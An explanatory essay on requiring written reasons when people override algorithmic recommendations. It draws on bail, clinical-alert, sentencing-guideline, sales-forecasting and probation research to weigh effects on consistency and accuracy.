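# Requiring a written reason when a person overrides a confident decision-support system

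## What is a requirement to justify an override, and what is it for?

A requirement to justify an override is a rule that a person who departs from a computer's recommendation must record a reason before the decision takes effect. Hospitals, courts and public agencies have such rules. The British Home Office uses a tool that picks out immigration cases and recommends the next enforcement step. An official who agrees clicks one button marked "accept". An official who disagrees has to tick boxes and write an explanation, according to Guardian reporting relayed by EIN, an immigration-law information service. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that accepting means the action is appropriate and rejecting means it is not, so the two answers formally have equal standing, although rejecting takes more work.

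The Home Office's tool is a decision-support system, which is software or a scoring rule that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. An override is a decision by that person that differs from the recommendation. A justification requirement is one-sided if people must justify overriding a recommendation but not accepting it. Friction is the time, effort and exposure to criticism that a procedure adds to one choice, and a one-sided requirement adds friction only to overriding.

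### Predictions and recommendations

What people call "the algorithm" can do more than one thing, as Kentucky's bail system shows. The state has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that took effect in March 2011. It has twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, a record of misdemeanor convictions adds 2, and the lack of a verified local address for the past year adds another 2. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with all three and no others scores 11, which is moderate. This score is a prediction of how likely the defendant is, compared with other defendants, to miss court or face another arrest, and it contains no instruction about bail.

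In June 2011, the legislature recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scoring did not change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses that the cut-off of 14 was a policy choice and was not dictated by the scores. About 90% of cases fell below it, whereas judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. A cut-off of 2 would have signalled that the legislature wanted more money bail than judges were setting. A defendant with 11 points has the same predicted risk under all three cut-offs, but would be recommended for release only under the cut-off of 14.

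A judge may override the recommendation and set money bail because she thinks this defendant is more likely to flee than the score implies, which is a disagreement about a fact. She may also do it because she thinks moderate-risk defendants in general should post money, which is a disagreement with the legislature. The court file looks the same in both cases unless someone writes down the reason.

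Albright places decision-making systems on a spectrum: no algorithm, a prediction alone, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that settles the outcome. Requirements to justify an override belong almost entirely with systems that make a recommendation, because a prediction alone gives people no definite decision to override, and a binding rule doesn't allow overrides.

A recommendation is confident when the system assigns it a high probability of being right, or when the designers treat it as the default. Kentucky's recommendations were confident only in the sense that they were defaults. Judges heard "low", "moderate" or "high" over the telephone, and Albright notes that these labels rank defendants without giving a probability. A system that does state probabilities is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the results, so that recommendations given at 90% confidence are right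 about 90% of the time. Anyone who wants to tie the requirement to a confidence threshold has to check calibration first. Even in a calibrated system, about ten in a hundred such recommendations are wrong and should be overridden, and the 90% figure doesn't help identify them.

### From a spoken phrase to a locked screen

In its lightest form, the requirement can be met with a few spoken words. After June 2011, Kentucky judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but they were already on the telephone with a pretrial officer, and Albright reports that a reason as short as "flight risk" was enough.

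In medicine, the software often interrupts a prescriber with an alert, and a prescriber who overrides it can pick a reason from a list, write one in, or do both. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, call these entries "override reasons". Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the lists used at ten American sites and found that the shortest had 3 options and the longest 100. Only two of the ten sites required a reason for every drug interaction alert that was overridden; at the other eight, prescribers gave one for 8% to 82% of their overrides.

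Free text takes more effort than a short menu because the person has to compose a reason. If colleagues will read that reason, there is extra friction, almost all of it from the exposure, since the typing takes no longer. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, studied three pilot schemes at a Chicago health system, aimed at opioid prescriptions, risky drug combinations in older patients, and tests that older patients probably did not need. A doctor who received an alert could cancel the order or type a reason, which then appeared in the visit report for other clinicians to see. A doctor who left the box empty could still go ahead, but the software inserted a line stating that no justification was given.

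A rule that brings in a second person is heavier still. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a scoring tool helps staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. When a score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the software sets the decision to "screen out", meaning no investigation. Under a separate high-risk protocol, it sets the decision to "screen in". Intake supervisors have the power to change either default and use it regularly, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department.

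The strictest option is a hard stop, which blocks the action whatever reason the user gives, either entirely or until someone else approves it. The literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a prescriber who must first call a pharmacist or a medical specialist. Wright and colleagues describe hard stops as rare in practice, even for severe drug interactions. One reason for caution is a case highlighted in the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, in which an alert close to a hard stop led to clinically important delays in treatment.

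This ordering is approximate. Scrolling through a hundred options may well take longer than typing four words, and needing approval from a supervisor who sits at the next desk and always agrees is hardly an obstacle. The friction staff actually meet is what matters, and the type of requirement is only a guide to it.

### Four purposes, and how they collide

Wright and colleagues found little literature on why hospitals collect override reasons, and drew up their own list of common motives. The motives across medicine, courts and public agencies fall into four groups.

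One purpose of requiring a reason is to deter weak overrides. A person with only a vague hunch may let the recommendation stand if disagreeing is made harder. Brown and colleagues describe the typed justification as a small speed bump that also makes the order feel unusual and raises the worry that a poor reason will look bad to peers.

Another purpose is to prompt thought, since someone who has to put a reason into words may notice that they don't have one. This is easy to confuse with deterrence. A tired doctor who cancels an order to avoid typing a reason has been deterred, but hasn't reconsidered the order. If the doctor instead starts to type, stops, and looks at the chart again, the requirement has prompted thought, even if the doctor then goes ahead with the order.

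A requirement can also leave a record for later review. In a hospital, the entry documents that the prescriber knew of the danger and had grounds for accepting it, which matters if the patient comes to harm or sues. It may also save the pharmacist a call, though Wright and colleagues add that reasons rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital. A defendant or benefit claimant can contest a recorded reason on appeal.

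Last, recorded reasons can show designers where the system fails. If clinicians who prescribe high-dose opioids after surgery keep choosing "Benefits outweigh risks" as their reason, Boxwala and colleagues suggest that the hospital might adjust the alert's threshold for short-term surgical pain. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest that if doctors repeatedly cite a diagnosis that does justify the order, programmers can add it to the logic so that the alert no longer fires for patients with that diagnosis.

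A design that suits one of these purposes may serve another badly. Designers want to count the reasons, which requires uniform wording. Boxwala and colleagues found "Inaccurate allergy" in one American health system's software and "Allergy is erroneous" in another's, and an analyst who fails to match the two will miss the pattern. A short standard menu solves that problem. But a patient's lawyer or a reviewing judge wants to know what was special about this case, and a standard phrase such as "benefit outweighs risk" doesn't tell them because it would fit thousands of other cases.

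Free text sometimes makes a better record than a menu choice, but often it does not. In two Saudi hospitals that had both a menu and a text box, staff used the box 13,461 times, and 68% of the entries were nonsense such as a single letter or "Gjgfh", according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Such entries get staff past the screen but give reviewers and designers no useful information. The Chicago doctors, who knew that colleagues could read their words, wrote real reasons, but these averaged only about 29 characters, the length of "pain not responsive to nsaids", which was one of the better entries. Three physicians rated all 560 reasons and could not tell in about two thirds of cases whether the decision had been clinically appropriate. They saw only the text in the box and not the rest of the visit report, so their ratings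 don't show whether the prescribing was sound, but they do suggest that the box makes a poor record by itself.

Deterrence and learning conflict more directly. When friction prevents an override, no reason is recorded, so a designer who reads the log sees fewer complaints and may conclude that the system has improved. When colleagues can see the reasons, people are probably also more likely to replace the true one with a phrase that nobody will question. A requirement that applies only to overrides produces no information about the people who accepted a bad recommendation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method, since reading justifications gives no insight into alerts that should have fired but did not.

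### Ten cases, two officials

Consistency is the degree to which similar cases get similar decisions, no matter who makes them. Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out to be correct. The two can differ widely, as a small invented example shows.

Ana and Ben work in a benefits office, and each independently decides whether to pay or refuse the same ten claims. The system's recommendation is right for claims 1 to 8 and wrong for claims 9 and 10. At first, neither has to explain an override. Ana overrides the system on claims 2 and 9, and Ben on claims 5, 9 and 10. The overrides on claims 9 and 10 are correct, and those on claims 2 and 5 are mistakes. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people depart from, is 5 in 20. Override accuracy, the share of overrides that improve on the recommendation, is 3 in 5.

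The office now introduces a one-sided requirement. Accepting still takes a click, but overriding takes three minutes of writing that a manager may read. If their habits stayed the same, Ben would spend nine minutes writing reasons for these claims, Ana would spend six, and a colleague who never disagreed with the system would spend none. But their habits may well change, possibly in several ways.

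| What happens | Overrides (of 20 decisions) | Overrides that were right | Right decisions (of 20) | Claims decided alike (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 5 | 3 of 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Both officials stop overriding | 0 | none made | 16 | 10 |
| Only Ana's override on claim 9 survives | 1 | 1 of 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Only the two mistaken overrides disappear | 3 | 3 of 3 | 19 | 9 |

When both officials stop overriding, consistency is perfect and accuracy is the lowest in the table. Claimants 9 and 10 get the wrong answer whichever official decides their claim. A requirement to justify overrides gives officials another reason to stop, but they can also stop without one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

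In the row where only Ana's override remains, overrides fall from five to one and their accuracy rises from 60% to 100%. But 17 of the 20 decisions are right, the same as before, because the requirement removed two good overrides along with two bad ones. An office that reported only the number of overrides and their accuracy would make the requirement look successful. Fewer overrides, better overrides and better decisions overall are separate results, so a study has to measure each one to show it.

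Real offices also have no record, or only a partial one, of which decisions were right. An agency can measure consistency from the decisions alone, but to measure accuracy it needs to know what would have happened under the other choice. McKay points out that in bail and lending, only mistakes of leniency come to light. A court can see when a released defendant fails to appear, but it can't see whether a jailed defendant would have appeared.

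## Did having to explain departures make parole and sentencing more consistent?

Researchers who study sentencing usually ask whether judges agree with one another, because no later event can show that a four-year prison sentence should have been three. In the early 1970s, American federal judges often disagreed. A research team sent identical case files to 50 judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and asked each for a sentence. In one case, the most lenient judge chose three years in prison and the most severe chose 20 years and a $65,000 fine, as Anderson, Kling and Stith recount in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). The exercise probably widened the gap, because the judges never met the defendants and made different guesses about how early the parole board would release them.

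At that time a federal judge could impose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum without saying why, and appeal courts rarely reviewed the sentence. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York who helped organise the study, called these powers "terrifying and intolerable".

### Between free choice and fixed rules

A fixed sentence for each crime would have removed the disagreement, but it would also have treated a drug courier like the dealer who hired him. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, had already described a middle way in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He accepted that officials need discretion, but wanted them to publish the policy they follow, give their findings and reasons openly, and treat past decisions as precedents. Under this approach, which lawyers call structured discretion, an official starts from a published standard and may depart from it, but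 has to explain why. One of the agencies Davis criticized was the US Parole Board, which decided when prisoners went free and did not tell them its reasons.

The Parole Board adopted guidelines of this kind in the 1970s, in the form of a grid. One side rated the seriousness of the offence. The other was a risk score from 0 to 11, based on factors such as earlier convictions and past parole violations, with high scores for the best prospects. The box where the two met gave a range of months to serve. Officials could go outside the range, but from 1976 Congress required them to give the prisoner specific written reasons. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) credits these guidelines with reducing disparity in the time prisoners actually served. The board acted after the judge, so it could release two similar offenders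 at about the same time even if one had received a much longer sentence.

Minnesota applied the idea to judges in 1980. Its grid sets a presumptive sentence for each combination of crime severity and criminal record. A judge who departs from that sentence has to identify "substantial and compelling" circumstances and put them on the record, and either side can appeal.

Congress followed with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished federal parole and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The federal grid has 258 boxes, one for each combination of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, explains how a case reaches its box. Trespass starts at level 4 and kidnapping at level 32. The judge then adds levels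 for facts such as the use of a gun and subtracts them for others, such as accepting responsibility. A kidnapper with no record faces 121 to 151 months at level 32, or 87 to 108 months if a prompt guilty plea takes off three levels. The top of a range generally exceeds the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

The grid is a decision-support system on paper. Like Kentucky's bail recommendations, its ranges are confident only because legislators made them the default.

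### What a federal judge has to write down

The duty to explain is in section 3553(c) of title 18 of the US Code. For every sentence, the judge calculates the guideline range, hears both sides, decides on a sentence and gives the reasons aloud in court. That is usually enough for a sentence inside the range, but if the range is more than 24 months wide, the judge must also explain the choice of point within it. If the sentence is outside the range, the judge must give the specific reason for leaving it and write that reason on a statement of reasons form, which has boxes to tick for the usual grounds and a space for the facts of the case. The requirement to give a written reason therefore applies almost only to sentences outside the range.

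The form goes to the Sentencing Commission, which counts the answers. Its report on the effects of a 2005 Supreme Court ruling (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2006) has a section on the reasons judges cited for sentences below the range. The public seldom sees the forms. According to *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019), the federal court in Massachusetts was for a time the only one to release the documents researchers needed to study individual judges. A judge who departs is therefore exposed mainly to scrutiny from appeal judges and the Commission, and much less from the press.

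At first, a judge could lower a sentence to reward a defendant for helping to prosecute someone else only if the prosecutor asked for it, which was a kind of hard stop. In the mid-1990s, judges made such departures in nearly 20% of guideline cases. Anderson and colleagues report that judges departed in another 10% to 12% because they found the case unusual, though the Commission had said it expected departures for that reason to be rare.

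### The rules tighten, then loosen

In 2003 Congress decided that judges were departing downwards too often, particularly in cases of sexual offences against children. The PROTECT Act restricted the grounds for downward departures in those cases and required judges to give more specific written reasons for any departure. It also increased the risk of reversal by telling appeal courts to consider departures afresh, rather than ask only whether the judge had abused her discretion, as they had before. Chief judges had to send the paperwork to the Commission, and congressional committees could obtain it from there.

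This lasted less than two years. In *United States v. Booker*, decided in January 2005, the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised the sentence a defendant could receive. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate and consider the range, and section 3553(c) still required them to explain their sentences.

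Three rulings in 2007 loosened the system further. *Rita* let appeal courts presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable, and the Court added that a judge who follows the guideline may need to say little. *Gall* barred appeal courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable and required them to defer to the trial judge, though a large departure still needs a stronger justification than a small one. *Kimbrough* let judges give disagreement with the Commission's policy as a written reason for departing. A Kentucky bail judge might also disagree with the people who set the recommendation.

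### How far apart the judges were

Two judges' average sentences may differ because one hears more serious crimes. Many federal courthouses assign cases at random, sometimes by drawing cards or envelopes, so over enough cases their judges see a similar mix of defendants. A lasting difference between their average sentences then comes from the judges themselves.

Anderson and colleagues used 77,201 cases from 26 court offices, filed between 1981 and 1993. They measured the expected gap between two judges in the same office, as a percentage of the office's average sentence. If one judge averages 32 months and another 27, the gap is five months, or about 17% of the 29.5-month average. Even two identical judges would show some gap by luck, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate luck from real differences.

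The expected gap fell by about a third, from 17% in 1986–87, just before the guidelines, to 11% in 1988–93. In months it fell by only about a fifth, from 4.9 to 3.9, because average sentences grew from 29 to 35 months. When the researchers followed the same judges from one period to the next, they found a similar fall, to between 8% and 13% depending on the years compared.

Hofer and colleagues also found a decline. According to Yang's summary, the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. Those shares are small because crimes differ much more than judges do. Anderson and colleagues object to treating a small share as a small problem. They give the example of education, which explains only part of the variation in wages, although an extra year can still matter a good deal to the person who gets it. Similarly, a difference of months in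 a sentence matters to the defendant.

After *Booker*, judges' sentencing diverged again. Ryan Scott, a law professor, published the first study in 2010, using 2,262 cases before ten judges in the Boston courthouse. Some of these judges still sentenced below the range in about 16% of cases, while others did so in as many as 53%. In cases with no mandatory minimum (a statutory floor that generally binds the judge), the gap between lenient and severe judges was more than two years. Yang, who reports these figures, doubts that they apply elsewhere. Disparity grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse, and several of Scott's estimates for sentence length were too imprecise to rule out chance.

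Yang's own study matched sentencing records to judges across the country. After she removed courthouses where cases did not appear to be randomly assigned, 270,334 cases from 2000 to 2009 remained. She measured how much judges differed by the standard deviation between them. In the table, 2.6 months means that a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average gives sentences 2.6 months longer for comparable cases. If the judges follow a bell curve, about one in six is at least that harsh. The last column leaves out departures that the prosecutor requested.

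| Period | Guidelines and appeals | Spread in sentence length, all cases (months) | Spread in sentence length, no mandatory minimum (months) | Spread in judges' own rates of going below the range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding; deferential appeals | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding; PROTECT Act | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory after *Booker* | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
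| Dec 2007 – Sept 2009 | Advisory; deferential appeals after *Gall* | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

The spread in sentence length doubled between the first period and the last. The published version, Yang (2014), *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, covers almost 400,000 defendants and also finds a doubling, from 2.8 to 5.9 months in the figures that Edwards and colleagues quote. In 2012, the Commission similarly concluded that outcomes increasingly depended on the judge. It repeated that conclusion in a follow-up, U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019), which compared judges with the average for their own city. Yang considers the 2012 analysis only suggestive, because the Commission did not adjust for differences in caseload and included courts that do not assign cases at random.

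All these studies compare averages, which can hide disagreement. A judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs may have the same average as a colleague with the opposite habits, even though the two would sentence the same defendant differently. The true inconsistency is probably larger than the published figures.

### What the written reason can take credit for

The narrower gap after 1987 can't be attributed to written reasons, because judges got a grid, a duty to follow it, a duty to explain departures and a real prospect of appeal at the same time. Congress had also just passed long mandatory minimums for drug crimes, which Anderson and colleagues suspect contributed substantially to the narrowing. Only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 ended in a guideline sentence, yet most of the narrowing had already happened by then, which supports their suspicion.

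The abolition of parole makes the comparison even harder, because Anderson and colleagues measured only the sentence announced in court. The old parole guidelines may have evened out much of the difference between judges by changing when prisoners were released. If so, the gap in time served was smaller than the gap in sentences before 1987, and it may have narrowed less afterwards, or not at all.

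*Booker* offers a better test, because it made the guidelines non-binding but kept the duty to explain departures. The spread in judges' own below-range rates rose from 3.2 points to 5.9, and then to 7.4 once appeal courts had to defer. The share of sentencing appeals that ended in a reversal or a return to the trial court fell from 36% in 2006 to 26% in 2008. Judges still filled in the form, but a higher court was less likely to reject what they wrote. This is fairly strong evidence that requiring a written reason does not by itself hold judges to a guideline. It doesn't show that the requirement has no effect, because federal judges have had to explain departures for as long as the guidelines have existed.

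Stricter explanation requirements did not clearly make sentencing more consistent during the PROTECT Act period. The overall departure rate reached its lowest point, and judges' departure rates moved closer together, though that narrowing is small enough to be chance. But the spread in sentence length increased. In cases without a mandatory minimum, it doubled from 1.6 months to 3.2, which is unlikely to be chance. This may be because judges also choose a point within the range and, when they go below it, decide how far. An official who counted only departures would have thought that the 2003 law was making sentencing more uniform.

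Part of the doubling came before *Booker*, so the decision can't explain all of it. Yang's figures for sentence length are also much smaller when she leaves out cases with a mandatory minimum, and she argues that prosecutors decide when to charge one partly according to which judge has the case. Some of the disparity that appears to come from judges may therefore come from prosecutors' charging decisions.

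A 2006 comparison of states by John Pfaff, a law professor, gives a rough idea of how much sentencing guidelines achieve when judges don't have to follow them. Edwards and colleagues report that voluntary guidelines were associated with reductions in sentence variation of up to 35% for violent crimes and 21% for property crimes, relative to states without guidelines. Binding guidelines were associated with reductions of about 57% and 54%. On these figures, the reduction under voluntary guidelines was about three fifths of that under binding ones for violent crime and about two fifths for property crime. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring reasons, because some states with voluntary guidelines, including Virginia, also ask judges to explain departures in writing.

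Edwards and colleagues studied both kinds of guideline in Alabama, which had none before 2006. The state then introduced worksheets that suggested a sentence. Judges had to note that they had considered the worksheet, but they could ignore its advice without penalty and generally without appeal. In October 2013 the suggestions became presumptive for many non-violent crimes, so a judge who departed from them had to identify an aggravating or mitigating circumstance. Using 221,934 sentences by 355 judges from 2002 to 2015, Edwards and colleagues compared the change in sentencing for crimes on the worksheets with the change for crimes that never had one.

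Average sentences fell by about seven months under the voluntary version, with the clearest effect among judges of middling severity. When the guidelines became presumptive, average sentences fell by almost two years, and the harshest judges changed most. Differences between judges also shrank. It makes sense that optional advice mostly sways people without strong views, and that changing how outliers sentence takes an obligation. But Alabama introduced the obligation and the need for a justifying circumstance on the same day, so nobody can tell which of them changed the harsh judges' sentencing.

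All such comparisons are hard to interpret, since judges who follow a guideline might have chosen the same sentence without it. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) avoided this problem by studying calculation errors in Maryland, where the guidelines are voluntary. About one worksheet in ten contained an error, so judges sometimes saw a recommendation that was too high or too low for the case. If judges considered only the crime and the defendant, these errors would not affect the sentence.

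For drug crimes, the recommendations did affect sentences. The effect was about half as large as the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences. The other half presumably reflects agreement between judges and the people who wrote the guidelines. For violent crimes, the researchers again found an effect about half as large as the correlation when the recommendation was too high, and a larger one when it was too low. For property crimes they found no effect, perhaps because judges see so many of these cases that they already have a sentence in mind.

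A number on a worksheet can therefore influence a sentence even when the number is wrong and the judge is free to reject it. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, is a more likely explanation than reluctance to write a reason. Maryland does ask judges to note a reason for departing, and a wish to avoid that small task may account for some of the effect. But the task is the same for theft as for drugs, so it doesn't readily explain why the effect differed between them. Yang's results also fit anchoring better. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never worked under binding guidelines, departed more often than judges appointed earlier, although both groups had to complete the same form.

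The recommendation itself seems to account for a good part of the consistency, and making it binding and enforceable on appeal seems to add more. No study has isolated the effect of requiring a written reason, but the years after *Booker* suggest that it is modest when nobody with authority is likely to reject the reason.

### Consistent, but just?

Critics argue that the federal guidelines made judges more consistent with one another but also led them to treat different people alike. The usual example is cocaine. For years, federal law treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder. If every judge had applied that ratio faithfully, there would have been no disparity between judges, but people caught with small amounts of crack would still have received the same sentences as substantial powder dealers. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use "disparity" only for differences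 caused by who decides the case, and they warn against reading their results as a simple vindication of the guidelines.

*Kimbrough* was a crack cocaine case, so some of the disparity that Yang measured after 2007 may come from judges who rejected a bad rule while their colleagues kept applying it. Congress cut the crack-to-powder sentencing ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010, which suggests that the judges who departed had good reason to. In a 2010 Sentencing Commission survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges thought that advisory guidelines, which left them free to depart, served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the mandatory system.

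Defenders of guidelines can answer that free discretion didn't deliver individual justice either. The judges in the Second Circuit study read the same file, so the gap between a three-year sentence and a 20-year one had nothing to do with the defendant. The same holds for the later studies, in which random assignment evens out the differences between defendants. When a rule is bad, departures help only the people who draw a sympathetic judge, whereas changing the rule helps everyone. I find this reply convincing about disparity but less so about timing, because a defendant sentenced in 2008 could not wait for Congress to act in 2010.

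Guidelines can make sentencing more consistent without making it harsher. Alabama reduced both its sentences and the differences between its judges. Average federal sentences did grow, and critics also complain that the guidelines achieved uniformity mainly by eliminating lenient sentences, but that severity depends on the sentence ranges the guidelines' drafters choose.

Discretion taken from judges went partly to people who did not have to explain their decisions. Under binding guidelines, the charge and the quantity of drugs largely fixed the sentencing range. Prosecutors chose the charge, and an undercover agent could often influence the quantity by deciding how much to buy. Prosecutors also decided whether to request a lower sentence for a defendant who cooperated, and their practices varied widely. In 1994, judges reduced sentences on that ground in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut, where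 a committee had to approve each request, and in 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. A defendant whose prosecutor declined to make the request usually had no written reason to challenge.

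## How often are people right when they overrule a good model?

Requiring a written reason can make decisions more accurate only if a good share of overrides are mistakes. Outside sentencing, we can often tell which overrides were mistakes by checking later whether a product sold, a new employee stayed, or a released defendant returned to court.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which trained staff and a simple statistical rule had forecast the same outcomes, such as students' grades or parolees' conduct. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the staff. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues report in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020) that later research has had similar results.

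### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data behind it, but nobody who heard the news would stick to 90%. This override is sound because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect is obvious without statistics.

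People rarely know something important that a good model has missed, but they often think they do. Sometimes they override the model because of a fact it has already counted. US federal probation officers score the people they supervise on 15 items and may then override the resulting risk level. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten sorted the officers' written justifications by topic in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*. Drug or alcohol problems appeared in 35% of them, failure to comply with rules in 17%, employment in 12% and criminal history in 11%. The score already includes all four. Other common reasons, such as electronic monitoring and unpaid financial penalties, seemed to have more to do with the officer's workload than with the person's risk.

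People also find causes for random movements. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) retell a story about the day in December 2003 when news came of Saddam Hussein's capture. US government bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture.

People's hopes also distort their judgment. Armstrong and Collopy (1998) point out in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* that a product manager may read a rise in sales as the start of lasting growth but an equal fall as temporary. They add that extra information can make people more confident even while their forecasts get worse.

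A person who made any of these errors could still give a written reason. An officer who counts a drug problem twice, for example, can truthfully cite the drug problem.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A firm can't know how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job, just as a judge can't know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label".

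Leaving out cases with missing outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a judge sees a hundred defendants with low risk scores, jails ten because something in their files worries her, and releases the other ninety. If her worries were justified, the ninety will behave better than the full hundred would have. A researcher who uses only the records of those released will conclude that the low scores were very reliable, and will credit the system for safety that resulted from the judge's decisions. If her worries were groundless, the researcher can't tell that from those records.

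The problem doesn't arise everywhere. A company eventually learns what it sold, whichever forecast it used.

### Sales forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 software-generated forecasts from four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company's subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products. Staff changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company.

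Changing a sales forecast improves it only if sales end up closer to the new figure than to the old one. If the software predicts 600 units and a manager raises that to 650, sales have to exceed 625 for the change to help. The change makes the forecast worse if sales are 620, because the manager was right to raise it but raised it too far, or if sales are 580, because the manager moved it in the wrong direction.

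At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 points. Big changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Reductions helped much more than increases, and over a third of the increases went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the error would have fallen by more than 20 points if these companies had allowed only reductions.

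They blame the poor upward adjustments on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They suggest that large adjustments do better because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong, so forecasters tend to make them only when they have reliable information. Small adjustments don't carry that risk, and some seemed to serve mainly to show that the forecaster was doing the job. If so, fear of criticism was already discouraging weak overrides without any form to fill in. But the study did not vary how exposed forecasters were to criticism, and large adjustments may do better because big events are easier to see coming.

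Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters never to change a forecast without recording an explicit reason. They did not test this advice and could hardly have done so, because none of the four companies they visited recorded reasons effectively, although 69% of companies in their survey claimed to record them.

When staff at the retailer raised the forecasts, the average error more than doubled, from 32% to 65%. But they were estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty rather than likely sales, and that number is higher. An override can look like a bad prediction when the person had a different aim.

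Armstrong and Collopy reviewed 47 studies and reached a conclusion close to Meehl's. Judgement improves a statistical forecast when it adds relevant information missing from the data, such as a decision to stop marketing a product, but biased or unstructured judgement makes the forecast worse.

### Probation officers who raise the score

The outcomes of probation officers' overrides can also be observed, because the people they supervise live in the community and can be arrested. The federal risk score runs from 0 to 18 and places each person in one of four levels, from low to high. Policy allows officers to override the level for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. Any other override is called discretionary, and the officer must write a comprehensive justification for it. A supervisor must approve both kinds.

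Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people for two years. Officers overrode the risk level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always to raise it. The researchers judged the effect with a standard measure of ranking, on which guessing would score 50%. This is the chance that a person whom the police later arrested had a higher risk level than a person they did not arrest, with ties counting as half.

For the 13,228 people with discretionary overrides, the original levels scored 67% and the officers' levels 63%. Officers had justified these changes in writing and supervisors had approved them, but the overrides still made prediction somewhat worse. For people whom officers moved because of a sex offence, the figure fell from 66% to 51%. Officers moved 93% of that group to the top level, and levels can't rank people well when nearly everyone has the same one, so the larger drop doesn't show that written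 reasons improved the discretionary overrides.

An earlier study of 58,524 people, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, shows the pattern more clearly. It compares people whom officers moved to the high level, for either kind of reason, with people who started at the same level and stayed there.

| Level according to the score | Arrested within a year, level unchanged | Arrested within a year, moved to high |
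|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

People with low scores whom the officers rated high-risk had about as many arrests as other people with low scores, and far fewer than people with high scores.

The officers might have been right about the danger and then prevented it through supervision. They made 3.1 contacts a month with low-risk people they had moved to the high level, or with people around them, against 1.1 for other low-risk people. More than half of all low-risk people whose level was overridden received treatment through the probation office, against a tenth of the rest. In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels, but both sets of levels cover the same people, so the totals have to match.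 The table is better evidence against it, because supervision would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly at three separate levels, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Supervision could still have had a smaller protective effect.

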